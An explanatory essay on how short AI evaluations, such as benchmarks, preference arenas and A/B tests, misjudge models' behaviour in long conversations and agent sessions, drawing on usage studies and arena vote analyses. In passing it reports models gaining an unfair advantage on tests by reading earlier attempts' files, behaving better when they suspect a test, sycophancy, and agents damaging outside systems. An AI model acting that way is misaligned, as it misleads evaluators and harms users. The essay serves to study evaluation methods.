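# Why short evaluations misjudge how AI models behave in long use

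## What a short evaluation measures and what it leaves out

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind agents, which work through a task on their own by calling software tools. Developers rely on evaluations to decide whether to release a new model, and everyone else relies on them to decide which model to use. In an evaluation, someone gives the model an input and scores the output. Most evaluations are short, covering one answer or a handful, and are scored straight away. But people go on to use the model for hours or months, and some of its faults appear only during that longer use.

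A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply. A *session* is one person's continuous use of the model, which may last one turn or hundreds. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results in a session or an agent's run. The *horizon* is how far into a trajectory, or how long after it, an evaluator keeps observing. A *short-interaction evaluation* judges a model on one or a few turns, at the time of the reply.

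### The tests in use

The simplest short evaluation is the single-turn benchmark, which consists of a fixed set of prompts, one reply to each, and a rule for grading. In classic benchmarks, such as the knowledge test MMLU, the model gives a brief answer that a program can check. These benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that the scores hardly distinguished a model trained as an assistant from its base model, although users strongly preferred the assistant.

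They responded by collecting preferences directly. Chatbot Arena, which they introduced in that paper, is the best-known *preference arena*, a site that ranks models by having people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, reads two answers side by side, may continue the conversation, and then picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both as bad. Only after the vote does the site reveal which models wrote them. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site (now called simply Arena) converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two strengths. Developers enter unreleased models under codenames. When the site was called LMArena, it told visitors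 that their preferences had already influenced training and the choice of which models to release.

A demonstration is a looser kind of evaluation in which somebody shows a model doing a task, usually in a run that went well. An observer learns something about *aptitude*, how well the model does on a task in its better runs, but very little about *unreliability*, the gap between its better and worse runs on the same task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, whose chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, so a presenter with three tries will nearly always have a successful run to show.

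In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to random groups of real users and compares the results. After OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of its release, its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) listed what the company looks at in these tests: thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns. Anthropic says A/B tests measure what users actually do, but take days or weeks and give little insight into why a metric changed.

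Short judgements also affect assistants earlier, during training, because developers train them partly on human preferences. The model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system that draws on people's judgements rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the higher-rated kind of reply more likely. As in a short evaluation, each rating covers a single reply. If quick judgements favour a trait that serves people badly later, the developer will train the model to have that trait and then select for it in evaluation.

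### Two averages and the gaps between them

Write $S(m)$ for the short score of a model $m$:

$$S(m) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim m(x)}\,[\,q(x,y)\,]$$

In words: draw a prompt $x$ from the test set $T$, let the model write a reply $y$, grade it with $q$ (a program, an expert or a voter), and average. What a user gets from the model over time looks different:

$$D(m) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (m,u)}\,[\,V(\tau)\,]$$

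Here $P$ is the *deployment distribution*, the mix of users, tasks, contexts and session lengths in real use. A user $u$ and the model together produce a trajectory $\tau$, and $V$ is the value of that trajectory, including its later effects. $S$ differs from $D$ in three ways.

A benchmark prompt is usually complete, tidy and the first message in a conversation, while a real request may come at the fourteenth turn, half specified, after a pasted document and a company's standing instructions. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that installs the same model twice. One installation answers a question about a drug interaction directly. The other has instructions to ask about history, current medicines and allergies before recommending anything, a difference that no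 test of the model alone can detect.

Evaluators can narrow this gap by starting from a *conversation prefix*, the part of a real conversation up to a given user message, and having the new model write the next reply. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with synthetic conversations, comparing replies to the same request posed alone and at the end of a conversation of up to eight user turns. An older model had written all the earlier replies. Eight of ten models scored lower in conversation. GPT-5 Chat's win rate against a fixed set of reference answers, for instance, fell modestly from 88.5% to 83.5%. Because every model was given the same history, these results don't show how a model's own earlier replies might make its later ones worse.

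Short evaluations can miss the feedback that occurs in real use, where a model's replies become part of what it reads next and the user reacts to them. A model may base its fifth reply on a wrong guess it made in its second. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports that average scores dropped from 90% to 65% when models received an instruction piece by piece instead of all at once. Arena lets visitors continue a conversation before voting, but it draws new models after each vote even if the visitor stays in the same chat, so a later reply may build on text that another model wrote.

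Short evaluations also leave out how the user responds to the model. What people do with an answer depends on whether they can check it, but when Vishwarupe and colleagues had coders review eleven alignment benchmarks, the coders found none that scored whether a reply helps the user verify it. Including the user's responses in an evaluation requires live people or a *user simulator*, which is a program, usually another language model, that plays the user.

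A grader who scores a reply immediately can't know what effect it later had. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when the real test is whether a reservation exists in the database, which a quick query can check. Other *delayed outcomes*, results for the user that an evaluator measures after the interaction, take much longer to check, such as whether code still works months later or whether advice helped. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a safety test, but the student's decisions and attachments shift in a worrying direction. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *longitudinal effects* for such changes, which grow or first appear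 as the time horizon lengthens. Both papers argue for a programme of measurement. They make the mechanism plausible but don't establish how common it is.

With a common scale one can split the total error among the gaps. Let $C(m)$ be the average grade of a single reply when the contexts come from real use but somebody else wrote the history, and $F(m)$ the average on-the-spot grade along trajectories that $m$ itself helped to produce. Then

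$$S - D = (S - C) + (C - F) + (F - D)$$

with one bracket each for context, feedback and timing. A common scale is a lot to ask, since a share of votes and the worth of a month's advice have no natural unit in common, but the split makes clear which gaps a given test leaves open.

| Test | Where the contexts come from | Do the model's replies shape what follows? | When the judgement falls |
|---|---|---|---|
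| Single-turn benchmark | Test designers | No | At once |
| Preference arena | Visitors to the site | Only until the vote | At once |
| Demonstration | The presenter | Sometimes | At once |
| A/B test | Real use | Yes | Within days or weeks, mostly from ratings and usage |

Comparing long tasks with different short tasks does not isolate the effect of conversation length. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, 419 multi-turn tasks scored 0.685 on average and 299 single-turn tasks scored 0.742. The longer tasks may have been harder or marked more strictly, and the paper does not attribute the difference to conversation length. It also reports an attempt to have clinicians mark the decline in quality turn by turn, which was abandoned because their agreement was barely better than chance.

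### Level, ranking and direction

"Short tests mislead" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

The *level claim* is that short tests overstate how well most models perform, or $S(m) > D(m)$. In some cases, though, short tests understate performance. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's one-shot coding tests missed gains that appeared on longer and more complex work.

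The *ranking claim* is that short tests put models in the wrong order, so a buyer who picks the higher scorer gets the worse model. This does not follow from the level claim. If every model lost ten points in long use, short tests would overstate every model's performance but still put the models in the right order.

In practice, scores can shift without a matching change in how models rank. Chen and colleagues followed fourteen pairs of unchanged models on Chatbot Arena and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Yet across their whole sample, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Voters had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests how well a subset of a benchmark's tasks predicts agents' results on the full benchmark.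 Across several ways of splitting the data, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, while the share of variation in actual scores that the subset explained fell from 0.90 to as little as 0.54. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition with a planning track where scores averaged 11.3 points lower on hidden tasks than on public ones, though the two rankings still correlated at 0.69. None of these studies compares short use with long use, but they are a reason to require separate evidence for claims about ranking.

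Some small-scale evidence shows that one model's lead over another on a single request can disappear in a conversation. Among Graf and colleagues' ten models, two pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places between the single request and the conversation, though the models in each pair were less than two points apart on the single request. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, found a larger change. Llama-3.3-70B led a Gemma model by 5.1 points when the whole question came at once, but the lead vanished when the question came in pieces over several turns.

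The *direction claim* says which models gain from the error. It holds that short tests favour *eagerness*: answering at once, at length, confidently and agreeably, or doing more than the user asked, where asking, waiting or disagreeing would serve the user better. *Sycophancy*, siding with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, is the best-known variety. Let $z(m)$ be how much more eager a model is than the average model. The error then has three parts:

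$$S(m) - D(m) = a + b\,z(m) + \varepsilon(m)$$

The level claim says that $a$ is positive. The direction claim says that $b$ is. The remainder $\varepsilon$ covers luck and each model's own quirks. When a buyer compares models A and B, $a$ cancels:

$$S(A) - S(B) = [D(A) - D(B)] + b\,[z(A) - z(B)] + [\varepsilon(A) - \varepsilon(B)]$$

Systematic and random error can each make a short test rank models wrongly, and they call for different responses. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of metrology, defines systematic error as the part of the error that stays constant or "varies in a predictable manner" over repeated measurements, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably, usually around an average of zero. A constant $a$ is systematic by that definition, but it doesn't affect the choice between models. Only the $b$ term is systematic in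 the comparison itself. If $b$ were zero, short tests could still misorder models often, but knowing how two models behave would not tell anyone which one the test had favored.

Suppose model A would score 70 in long use and model B 68, but B's extra eagerness adds four points to its test score. B then wins the test by two points. Adding prompts and voters will reduce the random error $\varepsilon$, which makes the test more likely to rank B above A, even though A is better in long use.

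Selection makes a systematic error worse. If $b$ is zero, a laboratory that picks the top scorer from twenty equally good candidates will pick a lucky one, and the next winner may have quite different habits. With $b$ positive, the winner tends to be eager every time, and training on the same kind of judgement makes each generation a little more so. Evaluators who know about a systematic error can correct for it, as Arena already does by adjusting its ratings for style. The direction claim is the easiest of the three to refute, by measuring the errors of many models and checking whether they are related to eagerness.

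### Three other problems

A model can do well on a test and badly in use for reasons unrelated to the test's length.

*Test-set contamination* means that the model was exposed to the questions or their answers before the test. A model whose training data included the answer key to a mathematics benchmark may solve a problem correctly and then fail the same problem with new numbers. Anthropic had a related problem when Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the saved file history of earlier attempts. Using new questions and removing files left by earlier attempts address these problems, but a test that grades each new question once, immediately after the answer, still leaves all three gaps.

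*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. An agent that finds a bribe offer from "Example Corp" in an unusually neat inbox may guess that researchers staged the scene, and behave better than it would at a real company. This can distort a ten-hour test as easily as a one-line prompt. Even a model that never suspected it was being tested would still face unfamiliar contexts and the consequences of its own earlier replies in long use.

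Long-context recall is the ability to find something in a large amount of text. The usual test is to hide one sentence, such as a door code, in a very long document and ask the model for it. Models can be excellent at this. One design in the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) retrieves the hidden sentence almost perfectly from texts of up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Keeping track of a conversation takes more than this kind of recall. *FronTalk* (2026) tests models on building web pages over many turns. Cutting the limit on the text Claude Sonnet 4 had to read from 30,000 tokens to 10,000 raised one of its scores from 42.0 to 47.8, still well below the 76.1 it scored with a single-turn request. Because longer text can itself lower scores, Graf and colleagues kept their conversations under about 4,700 tokens, and most of their models still did worse in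 conversation than when given the task on its own.

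## How long and how varied real use is

Most conversations with a chatbot are short. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when its creators offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish the transcripts. In a random sample of these conversations, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that about 67% had two user turns or fewer. In 3%, the user typed only a greeting. The collection is old by now, and it probably contains less private conversation than ordinary use does, because its contributors knew that strangers might read what they wrote.

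A company's own logs avoid that problem. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer product, which about 10% of the world's adults were using by July 2025. The HBS AI Institute puts the sample at roughly 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million for the whole analysis. Software sorted the messages, and no researcher read them.

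Nearly 80% of conversations involved practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and a small share involved programming. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%, so a test set of workplace tasks would miss most of this use.

Users also come back often. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports 2.5 billion messages a day from more than 700 million weekly users, or about 25 messages per person per week. This average doesn't distinguish 25 separate questions from one long conversation.

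### Sessions with coding agents

Coding agents make turn counts harder to interpret, because one turn may include dozens of actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, but each user message led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than a hundred. The study excludes non-interactive runs, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

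Some sessions last much longer than four turns. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions that developers had made public between September 2024 and April 2026. When the agent worked inside a code editor, the median session had three user turns and the 95th percentile was 25. On the command line, where developers tend to hand over broader tasks, the median was five and the 95th percentile was 59.

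*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection that runs to September 2026 and partly overlaps with Tang and colleagues' data. Excluding apparent bots, it holds almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages from 707 public code repositories. The mean is about 13 user messages per session, far above the command-line median of five, as expected if a minority of sessions are very long. Everyone in the collection chose to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

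Repeat use is common in this group. Of 589 users, 78% contributed more than one session, and the average was about 30 sessions per user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes people who signed up after September 19, 2025 and had reached 750 sessions by publication in February, or about five a day. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among newer users. An evaluator who recruits newcomers for an afternoon will therefore see them supervise the agent differently from how experienced users do.

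Agents usually work only briefly between human messages. In Anthropic's February study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and a smaller share of the newcomers' turns were long. Baumann and colleagues found a median of about 20 seconds for Claude Code and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. Developers interrupted or objected after about half of their messages.

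Those figures may understate how long agents now go without a person checking their actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that on several plans an automated check, rather than the user, would review each action by default. In October the company said it would extend this to most Claude apps.

Heavy users can also run many agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the first half of 2026. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee using Codex had agents running for a combined 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, which is possible only with several agents running in parallel. The measure leaves out scripted runs and pauses of more than 30 minutes. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, and outside the company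 about two thirds of users never ran two agents at once in the week studied. The Next Web pointed out that every number in the paper comes from a company with a financial interest in the product.

Coding sessions involve much more than writing code. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the most common identifiable request was to explain existing code, which made up 18% of messages, compared with 12% for creating new code. Only 13,530 of the 20,859 sessions that *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) drew from a commercial coding assistant changed any code. The mix of tasks also shifts quickly. In Anthropic's sample of 400,000 sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, while data analysis and document writing doubled to about 20%.

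### What to count

Long sessions can be a small share of real use when counted by session but a large share when counted by turn. In an invented set of 100 sessions, 90 have 2 turns and 10 have 50. The long sessions are 10% of the set, but they contain 500 of the 680 turns, or 74%. First turns, the only ones that resemble a single-turn benchmark, are 100 of the 680, or 15%.

The general rule is to give each session $i$ a weight $w_i$ and add up the weights of the long sessions, $L$:

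$$\text{share of long sessions} = \frac{\sum_{i \in L} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The answer is 10% if every session has a weight of 1, and 74% if each session is weighted by its number of turns. Sampling has the same effect. A session picked at random from the invented set has 6.8 turns on average, but a turn picked at random comes from a session with 37 turns on average, because long sessions contain more turns.

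Johnston and colleagues found that among people with individual accounts who used either ChatGPT or Codex, fewer than 1% had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the group's output tokens. Among engineers with company accounts, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens but 88.3% of all the engineers' tokens combined. The second figure is higher because it gives more weight to heavy users, while the first counts every engineer equally.

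Anthropic warns of a similar effect in its February study, which drew partly on a random sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls. But an agent that edits files hundreds of times has hundreds of chances to be sampled, so the figure measures software engineering's share of agent activity, not its share of customers or projects.

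Different questions need different units:

| Unit | Question it suits | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| User | How many people does a problem reach, and do they change over months? | How much of the activity comes from a few people |
| Session | How often does a piece of work end well? | How much happened along the way |
| Turn | How often does a reply go wrong? | Whether the bad replies all fell on the same people |
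| Harm | Which kinds of use most need testing? | How much use went well |

Counting by user requires linking each person's sessions over time. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts. A single mention may mean little, but a rising number over many sessions could be a warning, and an evaluator who scores each session separately would miss the increase.

The choice of unit can change how large a difference looks. Tang and colleagues counted episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or objected to the agent. They found 0.132 episodes per turn in code editors and 0.051 on the command line. But command-line sessions have more turns, so the gap per session is much smaller. The paper's percentages imply about 0.85 episodes in editors and 0.68 on the command line.

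Damage to systems outside the project, by contrast, was about three times as frequent per session on the command line as in the editor. The percentages imply about 34 such episodes in some 8,400 command-line sessions and 15 in some 12,200 editor sessions. These counts are small, a language model assigned the labels, and the two settings differ in their agents and tasks. Still, a buyer who looked only at the rate per turn would conclude that the command-line agents were safer.

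### Whether short tests cover most users

There is a good case for short tests. If two thirds of conversations end within two user turns, a test of one or two turns resembles most conversations, at least in length. A company that wants a chatbot to answer its staff's occasional questions may not need a longer test. Short conversations can also help predict failures. When Sheahan and Carroll had newer models answer WildChat messages, the results predicted the rates of ordinary chat failures in real use fairly well, but predicted the rates of failures tied to agents badly.

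First turns may also matter more than later ones. Johnston and colleagues used a language model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each Codex request from a small sample of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. In May 2026, the first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work. People tend to hand over the main job first and refine it afterwards. An evaluator could learn a lot from the first turn alone, but only by letting the agent finish the job.

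Many users can have long sessions even when most sessions are short, which weakens the case for short tests. If each of a person's sessions has a 10% chance of being long, the chance of at least one long session in ten is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Long sessions probably cluster among certain people, which would lower that figure, but many users can still have at least one. In Johnston and colleagues' sample, 25.6% of users sent at least one request in May 2026 that the model estimated would take a person eight hours or more, up from 2.1% in December 2025.

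Whether short or long sessions matter more depends on where the value and the harm occur. In the invented example, if every turn carries the same risk of harm, the ten long sessions account for 74% of it. For the short sessions to account for half, each of their turns would have to be about 2.8 times as risky (500 ÷ 180). That is plausible, since Tang and colleagues' editor sessions, which were generally shorter, had 2.6 times as many episodes per turn as the command-line sessions. Value may not grow with length either, since one good answer about a medicine can be worth more than fifty turns of small talk.

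None of these usage studies measures how both value and harm are split between short and long sessions, though several measure part of this. Anthropic's June study estimates what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace and uses the transcript to assess whether the session succeeded. It can't measure whether anyone later used the code.

For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat for replies that encouraged users to treat the model as human, become attached to it or keep talking. They kept 322 real opening messages that had drawn such a reply. They also found 229 conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply was fine but a later one was not, all of which a check of opening turns alone would have missed. When they tested recent models on both sets, violation rates were higher in the later turns, but the models ranked in a similar order.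 The researchers filtered heavily and removed near-duplicates, so the two counts don't show how common these cases are, and the five-turn limit excludes the longest conversations.

Tang and colleagues come closest to measuring the harm to users. In 90.5% of their 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and in 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse. But they could count only the problems that developers complained about in the conversation, so they missed developers who fixed the code themselves or gave up without complaining.

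Baumann and colleagues' collection may lack sessions whose work the developer abandoned entirely, because the logging tool ties its records to saved code. The recorded sessions had an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues show that if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the true total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6.

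## Why quick votes reward eager answers

People who vote in a preference arena usually see only one reply from each model. The case that their votes favour eager models has four premises:

1. Voters mostly judge a single reply.
2. They can see at once that a reply is long, neatly laid out, confident or friendly.
3. Any harm such a reply does tends to come later.
4. Voters don't allow for that later harm when they choose.

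If all four hold, votes overrate eagerness.

On two arenas, people usually voted after a single turn. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found that 88.7% of 137,113 votes on the French arena Compar:IA followed a single turn. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, recorded follow-up questions in only 86 of 1,291 valid comparisons. But early votes may still be representative of normal use, since about two thirds of WildChat conversations also ended within two user turns.

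A voter can notice a reply's length and layout before reading a word, although a voter who knows the subject can also spot a mistake quickly. In arena studies, researchers count bold text and headings because a program can do it, but a heavily formatted reply isn't necessarily an eager one, since it could consist entirely of clarifying questions.

The harm from an eager answer often comes later. If the model misread a request, the user has to write a second message, and if it praised a bad plan, the user finds out when the plan fails. But a long reply takes time to read immediately, and its benefits can also come later, such as when it answers the question the user would have asked next.

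The premise about what voters allow for is the hardest to establish, since regular users may have learned to distrust a confident tone. Suppose that, on a common scale, one unit of eagerness adds $g$ to a model's score with voters and $v$ to its value in long use. The bias from eagerness, written $b$ earlier, is then

$$b = g - v$$

Arena data can show that $g$ is positive, but that doesn't mean $b$ is positive, because voters may be rewarding something that really helps. Estimating $v$ would require following users after they vote, which none of the arena studies described here did.

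### From votes to ratings

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that model A, with strength $\beta_A$, beats model B, with strength $\beta_B$, is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Two equally strong models each win half the time. More generally, the odds that model A beats model B, meaning its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, are $e^{\beta_A-\beta_B}$, where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths. Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, and these can be used to compare even models that were never paired. Arenas then convert the strengths to a more readable scale. On the scale used by Zilinskas and colleagues, the average model has 1,000 points. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

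The calculation uses only which reply won, so a vote from someone who found one reply slightly clearer counts as much as one from someone who was badly misled by the other reply.

Style control adds the visible differences between the two replies to the same formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two replies in some feature $f$, such as length, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight of that feature in the votes. The regression can estimate $\gamma_f$ separately from the models' strengths because the same model writes more on some prompts than on others. *Does style matter?*, published by the research organisation LMSYS in 2024, introduced the method to Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran at the time, and applied it to length, headings, bold text and lists.

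LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two values. A 20-token difference therefore becomes about 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020), but about 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60). LMSYS then rescaled the results so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically vary.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and A's replies are always one standard deviation longer. A's odds of winning are 1.5, which correspond to a strength difference of 0.405, or a lead of 70 points. LMSYS estimated that each standard deviation of extra length adds 0.249 to the strength difference. Subtracting that leaves 0.156, or a lead of 27 points, so A would be expected to win about 54% of votes if the replies were equally long. If A's replies were two standard deviations longer, the same adjustment would put B ahead by 16 points.

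Length was by far the strongest of the four style features in LMSYS's data. When LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The style-controlled ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025. LMSYS warned that the method can't separate style from quality when they go together. For example, a step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning problem longer but may also make it better, in which case the adjustment removes some of the credit the answer deserves.

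### Bold text on Compar:IA

The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024 and collects votes much as Chatbot Arena does. Zilinskas and colleagues, one of whom works at Compar:IA, studied French-language votes that picked a winner between two models from a pool of 116. They reconstructed the text each voter could see when voting, because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote.

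Of the formatting features counted, bold text had the strongest association with winning. With the other formatting held constant, one standard deviation more bold text went with 19.0% higher odds of winning. The corresponding increases were 9.1% for headings, 6.6% for lists and 3.5% for emoji. Code blocks had no clear association with winning.

These features tend to appear together in long replies, so each estimate depends on which other features the regression includes. On the slightly smaller set of votes with complete measurements, the figure for bold text fell from 20.4% to 11.0% when the researchers added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. Length was associated with 8.3% higher odds. Varied vocabulary, which people can notice only by reading the reply, had a stronger association than either, at 16.8%.

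Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. In the regression that included only formatting, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning after one turn and 7.4% higher odds after two or more. If two models were otherwise equal, the one with that much more bold text would win 56.5% of votes after one turn and 51.8% after two or more.

Users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have cared less about formatting from the start, rather than becoming less impressed by it once they had more to go on. Some may have continued because their task was complicated or because both first replies were poor. Letting the effect of formatting vary by topic hardly changed the result, but the two groups could also differ in other ways.

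Length is also closer to eagerness than bold text is, and its association with winning did not clearly weaken over several turns. With all the features included, the association fell from 10.9% after one turn to 7.7% after several, a difference that could be due to chance.

To settle the matter, Zilinskas and colleagues propose randomly adding or removing formatting while keeping the words the same, then checking whether this changes more votes after one turn than after several. Their tentative explanation is that formatting guides readers who have little else to judge by. They cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies of learning materials, in which cues such as headings and emphasis improved, on average, what people remembered and could apply. Given that evidence, voters may be partly right to reward formatting.

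The differences between tasks fit this view. Bold text was most strongly associated with winning for requests for advice (38.9%) and summaries (34.7%), and showed no clear association for translations, where emphasis has little use. The researchers sorted the prompts by keyword and could not place about a third of them, so this breakdown is only a rough guide.

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live site in July 2026, turning on the arena's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first. That change isn't independent evidence that style control works, even if it matches a reader's existing belief that GPT-5.3 was the best model.

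Zilinskas and colleagues compared the vote-based ranking with seven capability benchmarks that don't use votes, before and after removing the influence of formatting. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven, although it should have agreed better if formatting only distracted voters. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation across 38 models fell from 0.717 to 0.703. All the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance, and the index comparison didn't include GPT-5.3.

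This is weak evidence against treating formatting as pure bias. It is even weaker evidence about long use, because these benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained problems. A ranking could match scores on hard science questions less closely and still better predict which model will serve someone well for a month.

### Longer answers in RSI Arena

Huang and colleagues studied whether AI agents can train other models. In autumn 2026, ten agents each turned the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant, choosing the data and writing the training code themselves. Visitors to a language-model conference and people online then compared the assistants in an arena.

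The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Haste probably doesn't fully explain this, because the researchers counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic.

Many of the short answers may have been poor. The lowest-rated assistant, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained, gave answers with a median length of 61 tokens, and about a fifth of them were under 150 characters. Huang and colleagues estimated the effects of style and model strength together and found a weight of 0.169 for length, with a margin of error that included zero. Lists and bold text had larger, clearly positive weights. The 72% therefore partly reflects which assistants wrote the long answers.

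The researchers next gave each agent the votes on its own assistant, without explaining what they showed, and three more days to improve it. Five of the ten assistants then gave longer answers. The median length of answers from DeepSeek's assistant rose from 61 tokens to 508, and its deficit against NVIDIA's own assistant shrank from 207 points to 35. Both deficits adjust for length and formatting, so the longer answers probably contained more of what people wanted.

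Assistants could also do well with shorter answers. The one that GPT-6 Astra trained cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with NVIDIA's on the style-adjusted ratings. Benchmark scores barely changed, and the assistants that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on benchmarks. One assistant also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, though nothing in the study links that change to the votes.

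The features associated with winning differ between sets of votes. The table shows the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation in each feature, calculated from the published weights.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 (LMSYS) | RSI Arena, first round (Huang and colleagues) | RSI Arena, second round | Compar:IA, all features (Zilinskas and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
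| Length | +28% | +18% | +48% | +8% |
| Lists | +3% | +34% | +25% | +2% |
| Headings | +2% | −1% | +12% | +7% |
| Bold text | +2% | +25% | −1% | +11% |

The Compar:IA column scales the features differently and adjusts for more of them, so only the order within that column can be compared with the others. The RSI Arena estimates have wide margins of error. Even so, an arena that used another arena's style weights could easily correct for the wrong thing.

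### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and an experimental chat version of one of them, Maverick, reached second place on LMArena, as Arena was then called. The version Meta released for download was different. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version dropped to fifth place with style control. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

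LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental model wrote long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also promised to add the standard version and update its policies. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental.

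The fall from 2nd to 32nd doesn't measure the value of style, because the two versions may have differed in other ways and many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores. Style control accounted for only three of the thirty places. Voters must also have preferred the tuned version for reasons other than length and formatting.

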